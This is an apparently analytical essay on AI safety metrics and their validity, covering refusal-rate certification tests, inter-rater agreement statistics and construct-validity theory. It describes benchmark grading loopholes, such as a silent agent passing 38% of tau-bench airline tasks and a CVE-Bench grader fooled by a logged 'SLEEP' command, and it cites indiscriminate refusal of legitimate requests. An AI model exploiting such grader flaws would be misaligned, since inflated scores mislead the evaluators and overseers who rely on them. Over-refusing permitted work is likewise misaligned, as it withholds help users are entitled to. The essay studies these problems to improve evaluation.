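# Standardizing AI safety metrics before they are shown to be valid

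## From a safety property to a certificate

An AI safety metric is a number meant to measure a safety-related property of an AI system, such as how well a chatbot resists misuse or how fairly a hiring tool treats applicants. Laws, technical standards and audit schemes increasingly specify which numbers a developer should compute and how. A shared method lets people compare systems and lets outsiders check a developer's calculations. But a clearly specified method can still produce a number that has little to do with the property it is named after, and lawmakers and standards bodies have often settled on a method before anyone tested whether the number tracks the property.

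People already make decisions on such numbers. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, point to static benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) in release criteria, marketing, procurement guidelines and policy debates, even though these tests are poorly suited to predicting how a system behaves in real use. Getting from a property to a decision takes five steps, usually with different people at each:

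1. Somebody picks a property to care about.
2. Researchers define a metric for it.
3. A legislature or standards body fixes how to compute the metric, sometimes with a pass mark.
4. An assessor checks whether the developer met the written requirements, and issues a certificate if so.
5. A regulator, a customer or a member of the public relies on the certificate.

Suppose a company wants to offer a chatbot that someone might use to do harm. An assessor sends the chatbot 300 dangerous requests from a fixed list, and it refuses 291, or 97%. The pass mark is 95%, so the company gets its certificate. A hospital looking for a chatbot then takes the certificate to mean that this one is safe to deploy.

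The company is made up, but the test is close to a real one. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services that took effect in November 2025, describes a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The assessor draws at least 300 from each. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. These two rates are among several results that together determine whether the verdict is "compliant" or "non-compliant".

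### The property and the number

The chain starts with what psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, calls a construct: a property one wants to know about but cannot observe directly. Intelligence is the classic example. For the chatbot, the construct is resistance to misuse.

People disagree about what constructs like this mean. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, and nearly half of those definitions were contested, including definitions of harmlessness.

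A metric is a rule that turns observations of a system into a number, together with the data and scoring procedure it needs. "Refusal rate" on its own isn't a metric yet. The formula is trivial:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of requests, and $r_i$ is 1 if the scorer counts the reply to request $i$ as a refusal and 0 otherwise. The formula leaves the important choices open: which requests to use, in which languages, how many tries to make at each, and whether a person or another AI model decides what counts as a refusal.

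Each of those choices narrows the property being measured. "Resists misuse" becomes "declines dangerous requests", which becomes "declined these 300 requests on this occasion, according to this scorer". *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which test prompts stand in for safety and scores stand in for the model's responses to those prompts.

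The Standardization Administration of China standard shows how much the list of requests matters. Its refusal questions must cover 17 risks. Eight are kinds of content at odds with socialist core values, such as inciting subversion of the state, promoting terrorism or spreading false information, and nine are kinds of discrimination. None of the 17 is specifically about instructions for building a weapon or breaking into a computer, although a catch-all category for other illegal content may cover them. A foreign buyer who takes "refuses dangerous requests" to mean requests about bioweapons has a different construct in mind from the one the drafters chose.

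### What an outsider can check about the number

An outsider can check a metric's formal properties without knowing whether it tracks the construct. These properties are its formula, its scale, the sample size, whether a second run gives the same answer, and how much uncertainty comes with the score. If the 300 requests in the example are a random draw from a large bank, then 291 refusals give a 95% confidence interval of about 94% to 98% for the refusal rate on the whole bank. This uncertainty matters when there is a pass mark, because a model that would refuse only 93% of the whole bank still has roughly a one-in-ten chance of scoring 95% or better on a draw of 300. These calculations are easy, but people often skip them. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

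Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. It is a problem for refusal tests because a chatbot may open with a warning and then supply half of what the user wanted, and someone has to decide whether that was a refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of refusals by language models, compares different evaluators. They agreed almost perfectly on how often models wrongly refuse harmless requests, with a correlation of 0.990. The correlation was only 0.356 for how often models comply with harmful requests, the score that matters most for safety, and the evaluators disagreed mainly over replies with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

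A standard could fix that by requiring every assessor to use the same AI model, with the same instructions, as the judge. Their scores would then mostly agree, but they would also share the judge's mistakes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, makes the general point that reliability is necessary but not enough, since a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of what it is meant to measure.

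### How binding the metric is

A standard turns one research group's choice of metric into a shared one. Standards vary a lot in how much force they have, and we distinguish four degrees.

The strongest form of standardization is a metric that the law requires someone to compute. For hiring software, New York City requires an independent auditor to calculate an "impact ratio" that compares how candidates from different demographic groups fare. The next strongest is a metric whose use earns a legal presumption of compliance. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities presume that a product meeting an officially cited "harmonised standard" also meets the legal requirements the standard covers, until someone shows otherwise.

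A developer can ignore metrics in voluntary standards without breaking any law. Much official guidance on AI testing has no more authority than a voluntary standard. When NIST, the US standards institute, released a draft of voluntary practices in January 2026, its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledged that consistent practices for valid evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

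The Chinese refusal test, *GB/T 45654-2025*, is also voluntary on paper, since its catalogue entry lists it as recommended. It probably has more force in practice, because one of its purposes is to support the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion. It is hard to tell how much more. Editors at CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published an English translation of the Standardization Administration of China's text, find it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fast, fierce competition in the Chinese AI industry.

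The weakest degree is a metric that someone has only proposed. Yu and colleagues suggest one that starts from the refusal rate:

$$\text{exposure} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

Prevalence is how common a type of request is in real use, which they estimate from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They tried the formula on Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones, so both categories would clear a 95% pass mark. But hateful or toxic requests were almost three times as common, and their estimated exposure is about 69 per million queries, against 11 per million for self-harm. These estimates are more informative than the two similar refusal rates, but they leave out severity, and a bad answer about self-harm may well be much worse than a toxic joke.

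Very few AI safety requirements are both mandatory and tied to a pass mark. New York's law requires the ratio but sets no minimum value, and the Chinese test has pass marks but is formally a recommendation. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an international review of the evidence, many companies have published voluntary safety frameworks, but only a limited number of jurisdictions have begun to formalise requirements for managing risk. A certificate can still mislead its reader, whether or not a law required it.

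### What the certificate covers

Conformity means meeting the written requirements of a standard, law or audit scheme. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020) defines certification as a third party's statement that a product, service or organisation fulfils specified requirements, and a specified requirement as any stated need or expectation. The procedure is the same whether the requirement is good or poor. If the requirement is that a chatbot refuse at least 95% of a given set of questions, a correct certificate establishes that the chatbot refused at least that share.

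The hospital wants an assurance claim, which is a statement that a system is acceptably safe or fair for a stated use, offered with evidence to someone who must rely on it. For example, the claim might be "The chatbot is safe to deploy with our patients," and the evidence might be that the chatbot refused 97% of the requests on the list.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) use measurement researchers' terms to describe the step from test results to a claim about a model. The data are the individual passes and fails, the claim is about the model, and the warrant is what justifies moving from the data to the claim. For a safety test, much of the warrant is construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct for a stated use. The stated use matters because a refusal rate might be a good way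 to notice that a new version of a chatbot has become worse than the old one, but a bad way to decide whether patients should talk to it.

This part of the chain gets less attention than it needs. Only 53.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed presented any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. Official guidance on testing may not cover the subject at all. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, covers how to run automated evaluations but excludes refusal testing and the interpretation of results. That scope is reasonable, but someone still has to interpret the results.

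Researchers have found several reasons why a high refusal score may not show that a model is safe. The simplest is that the model may refuse indiscriminately. Youden's J detects this by subtracting the share of legitimate requests a model refuses from the share of harmful ones it refuses. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biological research prompts, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate but a J close to zero, meaning that it refused legitimate and harmful requests at nearly the same rate. The Chinese standard guards against this by testing models on both kinds of request. A model that meets both pass marks has a J of at least 0.90 on the sampled questions.

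Other failures are harder to fix. Stewart and colleagues examined HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard with four sets of prompts that plausibly test refusal. On three of them, almost every model passed almost every item, so the scores barely separate the models. The fourth, HarmBench, combines behaviours that don't vary together. It includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text alongside requests for help with chemical weapons, although whether a model recites a protected text probably depends more on what it memorised in training than on its disposition to refuse.

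Safety tests also differ from real use. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of safety benchmarks rely on isolated, single-turn exchanges, whereas a determined user can spread a dangerous request over a long conversation. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) points out that passing red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, does not fully guarantee safety, because real inputs may differ greatly from the ones the testers tried.

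The chatbot with the 97% score may still be safe. A model that answers a third of the dangerous requests on a list has a real fault, and it's useful to know that this one doesn't. But the score is a substitute for the safety property the hospital cares about. Drug trials use a similar substitute, called a surrogate endpoint, when researchers measure blood pressure instead of strokes. Researchers can eventually count the strokes and check whether the substitute was any good. Nobody has done the equivalent for most AI safety metrics, so it is unclear what a certificate based on one tells the hospital beyond the test result.

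## What conformity to a metric establishes

A correct certificate establishes that somebody computed the required number in the required way. This has some value because it rules out arithmetic mistakes and much cherry-picking. But a number can meet every formal requirement in a standard and still measure the wrong thing. On one benchmark for customer-service agents, for example, an agent that did nothing scored 38%.

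### The agent that did nothing

*τ-bench* (2024) introduced a test in which an AI agent, a model that can use software tools, handles customers for an airline or an online shop. Another model simulates the customer. The agent gets a written policy and access to a database of bookings or orders. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with its correct final state, and the agent passes if the two match.

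Some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket, apply the rules and decline, which leaves the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, noticed that an agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, and the same method works on 6% of the retail tasks. In the benchmark's original paper, an agent built on GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, passed about 35% of the airline tasks.

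Some newer models also scored below 38%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports scores on 50 airline tasks of 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 30% for GPT-5 and 20% for o3. The score combines two kinds of success, taking required actions and withholding forbidden ones, so o3's result doesn't show that it is worse at customer service than an agent that never replies. An agent could pass 19 of the 50 tasks, or 38%, by doing nothing. It would matter a lot to an airline if the agent had instead earned that score by completing 19 of the 31 tasks that require action and wrongly granting every forbidden request.

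### What a standard can fix in advance

A standards body that wanted to adopt the airline score could start by fixing the formula, which is the share of tasks passed, so that two assessors would get the same number from the same results. But some choices that affect the score aren't in the formula. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) describes one for τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench. The official code deletes all of a model's earlier reasoning as the conversation goes on. Keeping the reasoning since the customer's last message raised scores by 3 to 5 points, and the developers reported the higher results. A standard can fix that setting too, but someone still has to find out which setting is closer to how companies will run the agent.

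A bounded scale rules out impossible values and lets people plot different systems on one axis, but readers can't tell from the scale alone what the ends of the axis mean. An agent with no ability scores 38%, though a reader would naturally assume it scores 0%.

A required sample size, with a confidence interval, discourages people from reading too much into small differences. If the 50 tasks are a random draw from a larger pool, GPT-5's 30% has a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 44%. With 5,000 tasks, the interval would shrink to about 29% to 31%. But this is still an interval for the share of tasks that the grading program would pass. More tasks of the same kind give a more precise estimate of the same flawed quantity. (Rare harms need very large samples for a different reason, which is that a small test will probably miss them.)

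Repeatability rules out a lucky run. The silent agent's score is perfectly repeatable, since it gets 38% every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls the database check a "rigorous, deterministic evaluation criterion" that captures whether the agent understood the task and took the right actions in the right order. The check is deterministic, but passing it doesn't show either of those things, since the silent agent gets its 38% without understanding the task or taking any action.

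Documentation is probably the most useful formal requirement, because it helps outsiders find the other problems. Zhu and colleagues propose a checklist that asks benchmark developers to publish their data and code, say which capability they mean to measure, disclose known flaws, report statistical significance and compare results with suitable baselines. They applied it to ten open-source benchmarks. All ten fell short on reporting, and eight had design weaknesses that their developers didn't acknowledge. If developers had been required to report the score of an agent that does nothing, readers would have seen that it scored 38%, compared with GPT-4o's 35%. Still, an assessor can confirm that developers have explained why a test measures the capability without knowing whether the explanation is any good.

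These flaws can also hurt a model's developer. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit real security holes in websites. For one type of attack, its grader checked the database log for a "SLEEP" command but not whether the command had run. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated agents' success by 32.5%. A developer trying to show that its model is not a hacking risk would have gotten a score that overstated the risk.

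### Agreement between raters

A program can compare two databases, but a person or another model usually has to judge whether a chatbot's reply was harmful. For such judgments, a standard can require that independent raters agree, so that the result doesn't depend on who did the scoring.

The most obvious measure of agreement, the percentage of items on which the raters agree, can be badly misleading. In the earlier example of a chatbot given 300 dangerous requests, two judges might each count 291 replies as refusals and nine as failures, but have no failures in common. They would still agree on 282 of the 300 replies, or 94%, and both would report a refusal rate of 97%.

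Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) explain in *Beyond kappa*, Cohen introduced it in 1960 to measure the agreement between two raters after allowing for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater assigned labels at random at their own usual rate. For the two judges, $p_e = 0.97^2 + 0.03^2 \approx 0.942$, slightly above the observed 0.94. Kappa is therefore about −0.03, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

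Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, given all the raters' pooled labels. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six of them. Most of the labels are 0, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement, and alpha is only 0.095, while kappa is 0.091.

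Kappa and alpha often have similar values, but alpha covers more situations. It allows any number of raters, missing ratings, and ordered scales on which small disagreements count for less than large ones. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommend alpha, which Krippendorff developed, as the standard measure. They also object that kappa treats each rater's own habits as part of the baseline, so a systematic difference between raters, such as one being stricter, can push kappa up.

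In the worked example, five observers rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.76, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.81. If a standard required at least 0.70, these ratings would pass comfortably, but if it required 0.80, there would be about a 95% chance that the true value was too low. Treating the four points as unordered categories lowers alpha to 0.48. So a requirement of "alpha of at least 0.70" doesn't determine whether these ratings pass unless it also specifies how to treat the scale.

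Two judges can agree perfectly, with a kappa or alpha of 1, and still make the same mistakes. If both count every reply beginning with "I'm sorry" as a refusal, both will misclassify a reply that apologises and then gives the requested instructions.

### How reliability limits validity

Low reliability makes it hard to show that a metric is valid, even when it is. Suppose researchers want to know whether a safety score $X$ predicts harm in real use, $Y$, across many systems. Both measurements contain noise, and noise weakens the correlation. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, gives the attenuation formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

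$$\rho_{XY} = \rho_{T(X)T(Y)}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

The left side is the correlation researchers observe, and $\rho_{T(X)T(Y)}$ is the true correlation, which they would observe without noise. The reliabilities, $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$, are each the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between systems.

If the safety score has a reliability of 0.49 and the harm measure 0.81, even a perfect true correlation will show up as $\sqrt{0.49 \times 0.81} = 0.63$. *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a meta-analysis of attractiveness ratings, reports a correlation of 0.70 between ratings of static and moving images. Each had a retest reliability of 0.73, so 0.70 was close to the highest correlation anyone could have observed, which was 0.73.

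If both reliabilities are 1, the formula reduces to the observed correlation being equal to the true correlation, which can have any value, including zero. Perfect reliability therefore removes noise but does not make the metric more relevant.

The formula assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a paper on yeast, shows why in its derivation, where unrelated errors inflate the variances but cancel out of the covariance. This assumption could easily fail for AI evaluations. If the same AI judge scores both the safety test and the records of real use, its mistakes may push both scores in the same direction, making the test seem to predict harm better than it does.

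A test's reliability can also rise without the test becoming more coherent. Ellis describes a questionnaire in which half the items measure one property and half measure an unrelated one. Its reliability, estimated with Cronbach's alpha (not Krippendorff's), is 0.35 with four items and 0.80 with 20 items of the same two kinds. HarmBench, which mixes copyright and chemical weapons requests, could in principle meet a reliability requirement the same way, by adding more requests.

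Psychologists often ask for a reliability of 0.70 or 0.80, but Ellis argues that neither figure has a convincing justification in research that compares groups. Researchers can compensate for noise by recruiting more participants. In one of Ellis's examples, a study that needs 42 participants with a perfectly reliable test needs 388 with a reliability of 0.10. Certification is harder because each certificate is a decision about one system, so the assessor can't average out the noise across many systems. Ellis explicitly sets aside decisions about individuals, and the argument therefore doesn't justify a low reliability threshold for certificates.

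### How often researchers report agreement

In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and related subjects and found that 26 (47%) report no chance-corrected statistic for agreement between raters. The true count seems to be 31, since another five papers report only raw percentage agreement, which isn't corrected for chance.

Not all of these are failings. Five of the 55 papers are guides, surveys or theoretical pieces with no ratings to report on. Several others present benchmarks like τ-bench, where a fixed rule does the grading, so there is no second rater who could disagree. Those benchmarks lack a comparison between the rule and human judgement. Caban cites a study by Gurram that made this comparison for a different benchmark. A grader that searched for particular text strings reached a kappa of 0.049 against human raters, about what chance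 would give. A single AI judge reached 0.567, and the two humans reached 0.835 with each other.

Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so 47% isn't an estimate for the whole field. The count is fairly reliable, since three language models independently recoded all 55 papers and their agreement with Caban and one another on which statistic each paper reported was 0.834 (Krippendorff's alpha). A broader claim that about 80% of the papers omit, misuse or incompletely report agreement statistics is much less reliable. Alpha for that judgement was only 0.549, and the four raters' estimates ranged from 61% to 84%, as Caban acknowledges.

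The paper proposes minimum values of alpha that depend on what is at stake:

| Use of the ratings | Minimum alpha |
|---|---|
| Exploratory tests of capability | 0.67 |
| Scoring safety, bias, fairness or risk | 0.70 |
| Decisions on deployment, compliance or regulatory reporting | 0.80 |

The 0.67 threshold comes from Krippendorff's earlier guidance, and Caban proposed the other two. The thresholds seem reasonable as conventions, but nobody has shown that certificates become untrustworthy at 0.79. Caban also worries that they will turn into compliance checkboxes.

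Caban's advice on what to do when raters miss the threshold may be more useful than the thresholds themselves. Caban cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of chatbots' replies about mental health. Their alpha was −0.203, so they agreed less than chance would predict. Caban advises against lowering the threshold in response. If trained experts disagree that much, nobody has yet specified the construct well enough to measure it.

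### Whether validities multiply

Caban also offers a model of how errors build up in an evaluation:

$$V_{\text{total}} \leq V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$$

$V_1$ is how closely the test's tasks match the ideal set of tasks for the construct. $V_2$ is how well results with simulated users match results with real ones, and $V_3$ is the agreement between raters, or between a grader and a human reference. If an evaluation loses 30% of its "valid signal" at the first stage, 20% at the second and 25% at the third, it keeps at most $0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.42$ of that signal. Caban calls the model heuristic, a "conceptual bound rather than a proved theorem".

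This multiplication is correct for a chain in which the construct influences task performance, task performance influences results with simulated users, and those results influence the final score, provided that every link is linear and adds its own independent noise. The correlation between the construct and the final score is then the product of the correlations along the chain, so links of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75 would give 0.42.

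Caban's three quantities aren't correlations along a chain, though, and the bound can fail. Suppose 30% of a test's tasks are off-topic, so that $V_1$ is 0.7, but every agent does as well on the off-topic tasks as on the others. The test then ranks agents just as a perfect test would. Or suppose the only flaw is noisy judging, with a reliability of 0.75. By the attenuation formula, scores will correlate with the true values at $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$, which is above the supposed ceiling of 0.75. Defining validity as the square of the correlation would avoid this second problem, but $V_1$ and $V_2$ would then need new definitions too.

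The model is also hard to apply. Caban couldn't calculate $V_{\text{total}}$ for any of the paper's five benchmark configurations because none had a usable $V_3$. The τ-bench estimates also contain an error. Caban converts the silent agent's 38% into a $V_1$ of 0.62 and enters it in rows labelled "retail", but 38% is the airline figure. The retail figure is 6%, which would give a $V_1$ of 0.94. With Caban's $V_2$ of 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English, this correction raises the product of the first two terms from 0.55 to 0.83.

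Caban suggests not basing consequential decisions on an evaluation whose bound is 0.50 or lower, and redesigning the evaluation if the bound is 0.30 or lower. The arithmetic behind the bound isn't sound enough to put those cut-offs into a standard, though it's plausible that several mediocre stages make an evaluation worse than any one of them would alone.

The silent agent's 38% also probably doesn't belong in $V_1$. Real customers ask for forbidden changes, so the test should include those tasks. The fault is in the grader, which scores silence the same as a correct refusal. $V_3$ doesn't reflect this fault, because a fixed rule always gives the same response the same score. Caban recognises that whether such a rule captures the construct is a separate question, which the model doesn't yet cover.

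Fixing the flaw means changing what the grader checks. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes τ²-Bench as requiring both the right final database and any messages the task specifies. A silent agent will fail every task that requires a message. Doing nothing would still pass a task that requires no message and no change to the database.

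## How construct validity is tested

Anyone who reads the airline benchmark's grading rule can see why a silent agent passes. It is harder to check whether a metric measures resistance to misuse, because there is no correct final state to compare a score with. Psychologists have long had the same problem measuring anxiety and intelligence, and their methods are probably the best guide to what a standards body should ask for before it adopts a metric.

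The usual definition of validity comes from *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), the joint guidelines of three American professional associations (AERA, APA and NCME). It ties validity to a stated interpretation and use of the scores, so a test can be shown to be valid only for a particular purpose.

In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health by Yu and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each gave replies below a "good" standard 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mainly because its platform share in the estimate is 59%, compared with 3% for the Anthropic model. A regulator could reasonably use the burden estimate to decide where to look first, but a parent shouldn't use it to choose a chatbot.

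### A network of predictions

Some tests are easy to validate. An employer who has job applicants manipulate blocks wants to know how well they will later do the job, so the employer can correlate their test scores with their job performance, which serves as the criterion. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with cases where no adequate criterion exists. For example, there is no definitive record of how anxious each person really is to compare with scores on an anxiety test.

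"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. If X is used only to predict sweaty palms, the correlation is enough. If a psychologist claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations become relevant. For example, X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail. If so, the correlation with sweating should be different when the threat is financial.

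Cronbach and Meehl imagine further studies in which X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how much worse people think after painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. X hardly correlates with social class or career aims. These results make it fairly plausible that X measures anxiety and implausible that it measures ambition.

A nomological network is the system of laws that connects a construct to observations and to other constructs. To test construct validity, researchers derive predictions from the network and check them. If two tests of the same construct fail to correlate as expected, the fault may be in either test or in the theory, and the correlation alone can't show which. If the predictions hold, researchers can adopt the interpretation, but they can't prove it correct.

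Nobody has an agreed network for resistance to misuse, but a rough one might include these predictions:

- A model with a high refusal score should also refuse dangerous requests in wordings and languages that aren't on the list.
- It should still answer harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.
- Its score should fall if someone trains a copy of it to comply with dangerous requests.
- Skilled people who try to get dangerous help from it should succeed less often than they do with low-scoring models.

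A model that refuses everything would fail the second check, and a crude keyword filter would probably fail the first.

Cronbach and Meehl use the history of the thermometer to argue that testing can start without a trustworthy measure to compare against. People first judged heat by touch, and the expansion of mercury roughly agreed with their judgements. The thermometer then gave more regular results than touch did, such as nearly constant melting points, and scientists stopped treating touch as the standard. Expert judgements of chatbot replies could likewise serve as a temporary standard for safety metrics, but they have to be better than noise. The three psychiatrists in Caban's example agreed less than chance would predict, so their judgements couldn't have started the process.

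People also need to accept the same network. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. An international standard for "harmful content" would have this problem on a large scale. A buyer who rejects the drafters' account of harm has to validate the test again.

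### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Two tests may correlate because they measure the same thing, or because they use the same method. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Campbell and Fiske proposed separating these explanations by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and looking at all the correlations together.

One of their examples uses older data on schoolchildren. Peers rated the children's traits, and a word-association test was supposed to measure the same traits. These are the results for courtesy and honesty, with each measure's reliability in brackets:

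| | Courtesy (peers) | Honesty (peers) | Courtesy (word test) | Honesty (word test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy (peers) | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty (peers) | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy (word test) | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty (word test) | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

A high correlation between two different ways of measuring the same trait would be convergent evidence. Here the correlation is 0.13 for courtesy and 0.12 for honesty. Measurement noise explains only part of this, since the two courtesy measures have reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.28, and the attenuation formula would therefore allow a correlation of up to $\sqrt{0.82 \times 0.28} \approx 0.48$.

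Discriminant evidence, which would show that measures of different traits do not correlate too highly, is also missing. The word test's courtesy score correlates slightly better with peers' ratings of honesty than with their ratings of courtesy. Peers' ratings of the two traits correlate at 0.74, almost as high as the ratings' reliability, so the peers may have mostly reported a general impression of each child.

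The peer ratings' reliabilities, 0.82 and 0.80, would have looked respectable on their own. An AI judge could produce the same pattern. Suppose researchers measure the honesty and misuse resistance of many chatbots, first with fixed prompts and an AI judge, then with human testers in long conversations. If the judge's honesty and misuse-resistance scores correlate more strongly with each other than its misuse-resistance scores do with the human testers', the judge is probably responding to something general, such as a careful tone.

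Campbell and Fiske also discuss a test that failed because it correlated too strongly with a test of a different trait. A social intelligence test had parts on memory, comprehension and vocabulary, which correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another but 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching parts of a test of general mental alertness. The data provided no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

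A safety benchmark on which more capable models simply do better would be open to the complaint that it measures capability rather than safety. Cronbach and Meehl offer a way to estimate how much of a score's variation is irrelevant to what the test is meant to measure. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variation (0.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity. By the same reasoning, at least 64% of the reliable variation in a safety score that correlates 0.80 with general capability would be irrelevant to safety.

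Treating a correlation with capability as evidence against a safety metric assumes that safety is independent of capability, which is debatable. A more capable model may be better at recognising a disguised request for a weapon, which seems like a safety advantage. A standards body would have to decide how much of this overlap counts as safety before it could interpret the correlation.

### Consequences and causes

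Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), describes two general ways a test can go wrong. It can be too narrow and miss important parts of the construct ("construct underrepresentation"), as when a misuse test contains only single-turn requests. Or its scores can depend on something irrelevant to the construct ("construct-irrelevant variance"). For example, a weak model might fail to understand a dangerous request written in code and reply with nonsense. If the scorer counts that reply as a refusal, the model gets a higher safety score because it couldn't understand the request.

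Messick also made the social consequences of testing part of validity, which is more controversial. In his account, bad consequences count against a test's validity only when they result from the test being too narrow or measuring something irrelevant. Suppose a crisis charity stops using a chatbot because it failed a safety test. The lost service is evidence against the metric if the chatbot failed because the judge marked frank warnings about overdoses as harmful. If the chatbot really gives dangerous advice, the loss is something for policymakers to weigh and doesn't count against the metric.

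Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects to using "validity" for two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified. Messick laid out validity in a table that separates evidence from consequences, and interpretation from use. Shepard (2016) calls the table a mistake because it led people to separate aspects of validity that are inherently entwined, and thinks researchers should organise validation around particular uses. For a standards body, this dispute is mostly about terminology, because the body needs both evidence that a refusal rate reflects resistance to misuse and reasons to think that a 95% pass mark does more good than harm, whether or not it calls both validity.

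Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The concept of validity* (2004) that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. They think mainstream theorists focus too much on correlation and meaning, and too little on existence and causation. Among young children, for example, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. But learning to read doesn't make a child's feet grow, so shoe size doesn't measure reading ability, however strong the correlation is.

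Borsboom and colleagues' requirement that the measured attribute cause the score is harder for AI safety metrics to meet. Safety in the broad sense depends on who uses a system, for what and with which precautions, so it isn't obviously an attribute inside the model that could cause a refusal. A narrower attribute, such as a disposition to withhold instructions for making weapons, is a better candidate, and researchers could test the causal claim by changing the disposition and seeing whether the score changes. This gives standards bodies a reason to name metrics after narrow dispositions rather than "safety".

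A metric can be useful without passing a test of construct validity. If refusal rates reliably predicted how much harm chatbots cause, a regulator could use them without knowing why they did. But a correlation with no known cause may stop holding when developers change how they build their models.

### A validity argument for the refusal rate

These theories describe many kinds of evidence but don't make it clear which to collect first. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, worried that this lack of guidance encourages people to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get. Kane proposed first writing down the "interpretive argument", which is the chain of inferences and assumptions from the score to the conclusion. The next step is to build a "validity argument" that evaluates the chain, with most of the effort going to its most doubtful links.

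For the chatbot that refused 291 of 300 dangerous requests, the interpretive argument might be:

1. The chatbot really withheld dangerous help in about 97% of its replies.
2. It would do so about as often for other requests of the same kinds.
3. It would do so about as often when real users try to misuse it.
4. Withholding this help prevents harm.
5. A hospital can therefore deploy a chatbot that scores at least 95%.

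Brennan (2013), in *Commentary on “Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores”*, lists the inferences in Kane's later version of the theory as scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision rules. Steps 3 and 4 are both extrapolation, but they need different studies.

To check the scoring, experts could read a sample of the replies without seeing the scorer's verdicts, concentrating on replies that mix a disclaimer with some help. Small scoring errors matter when a result is close to the pass mark. If the experts found that 12 of the 291 replies scored as refusals had given dangerous help, the true refusal rate on this test would be 279 out of 300, or 93%, and the chatbot would fail.

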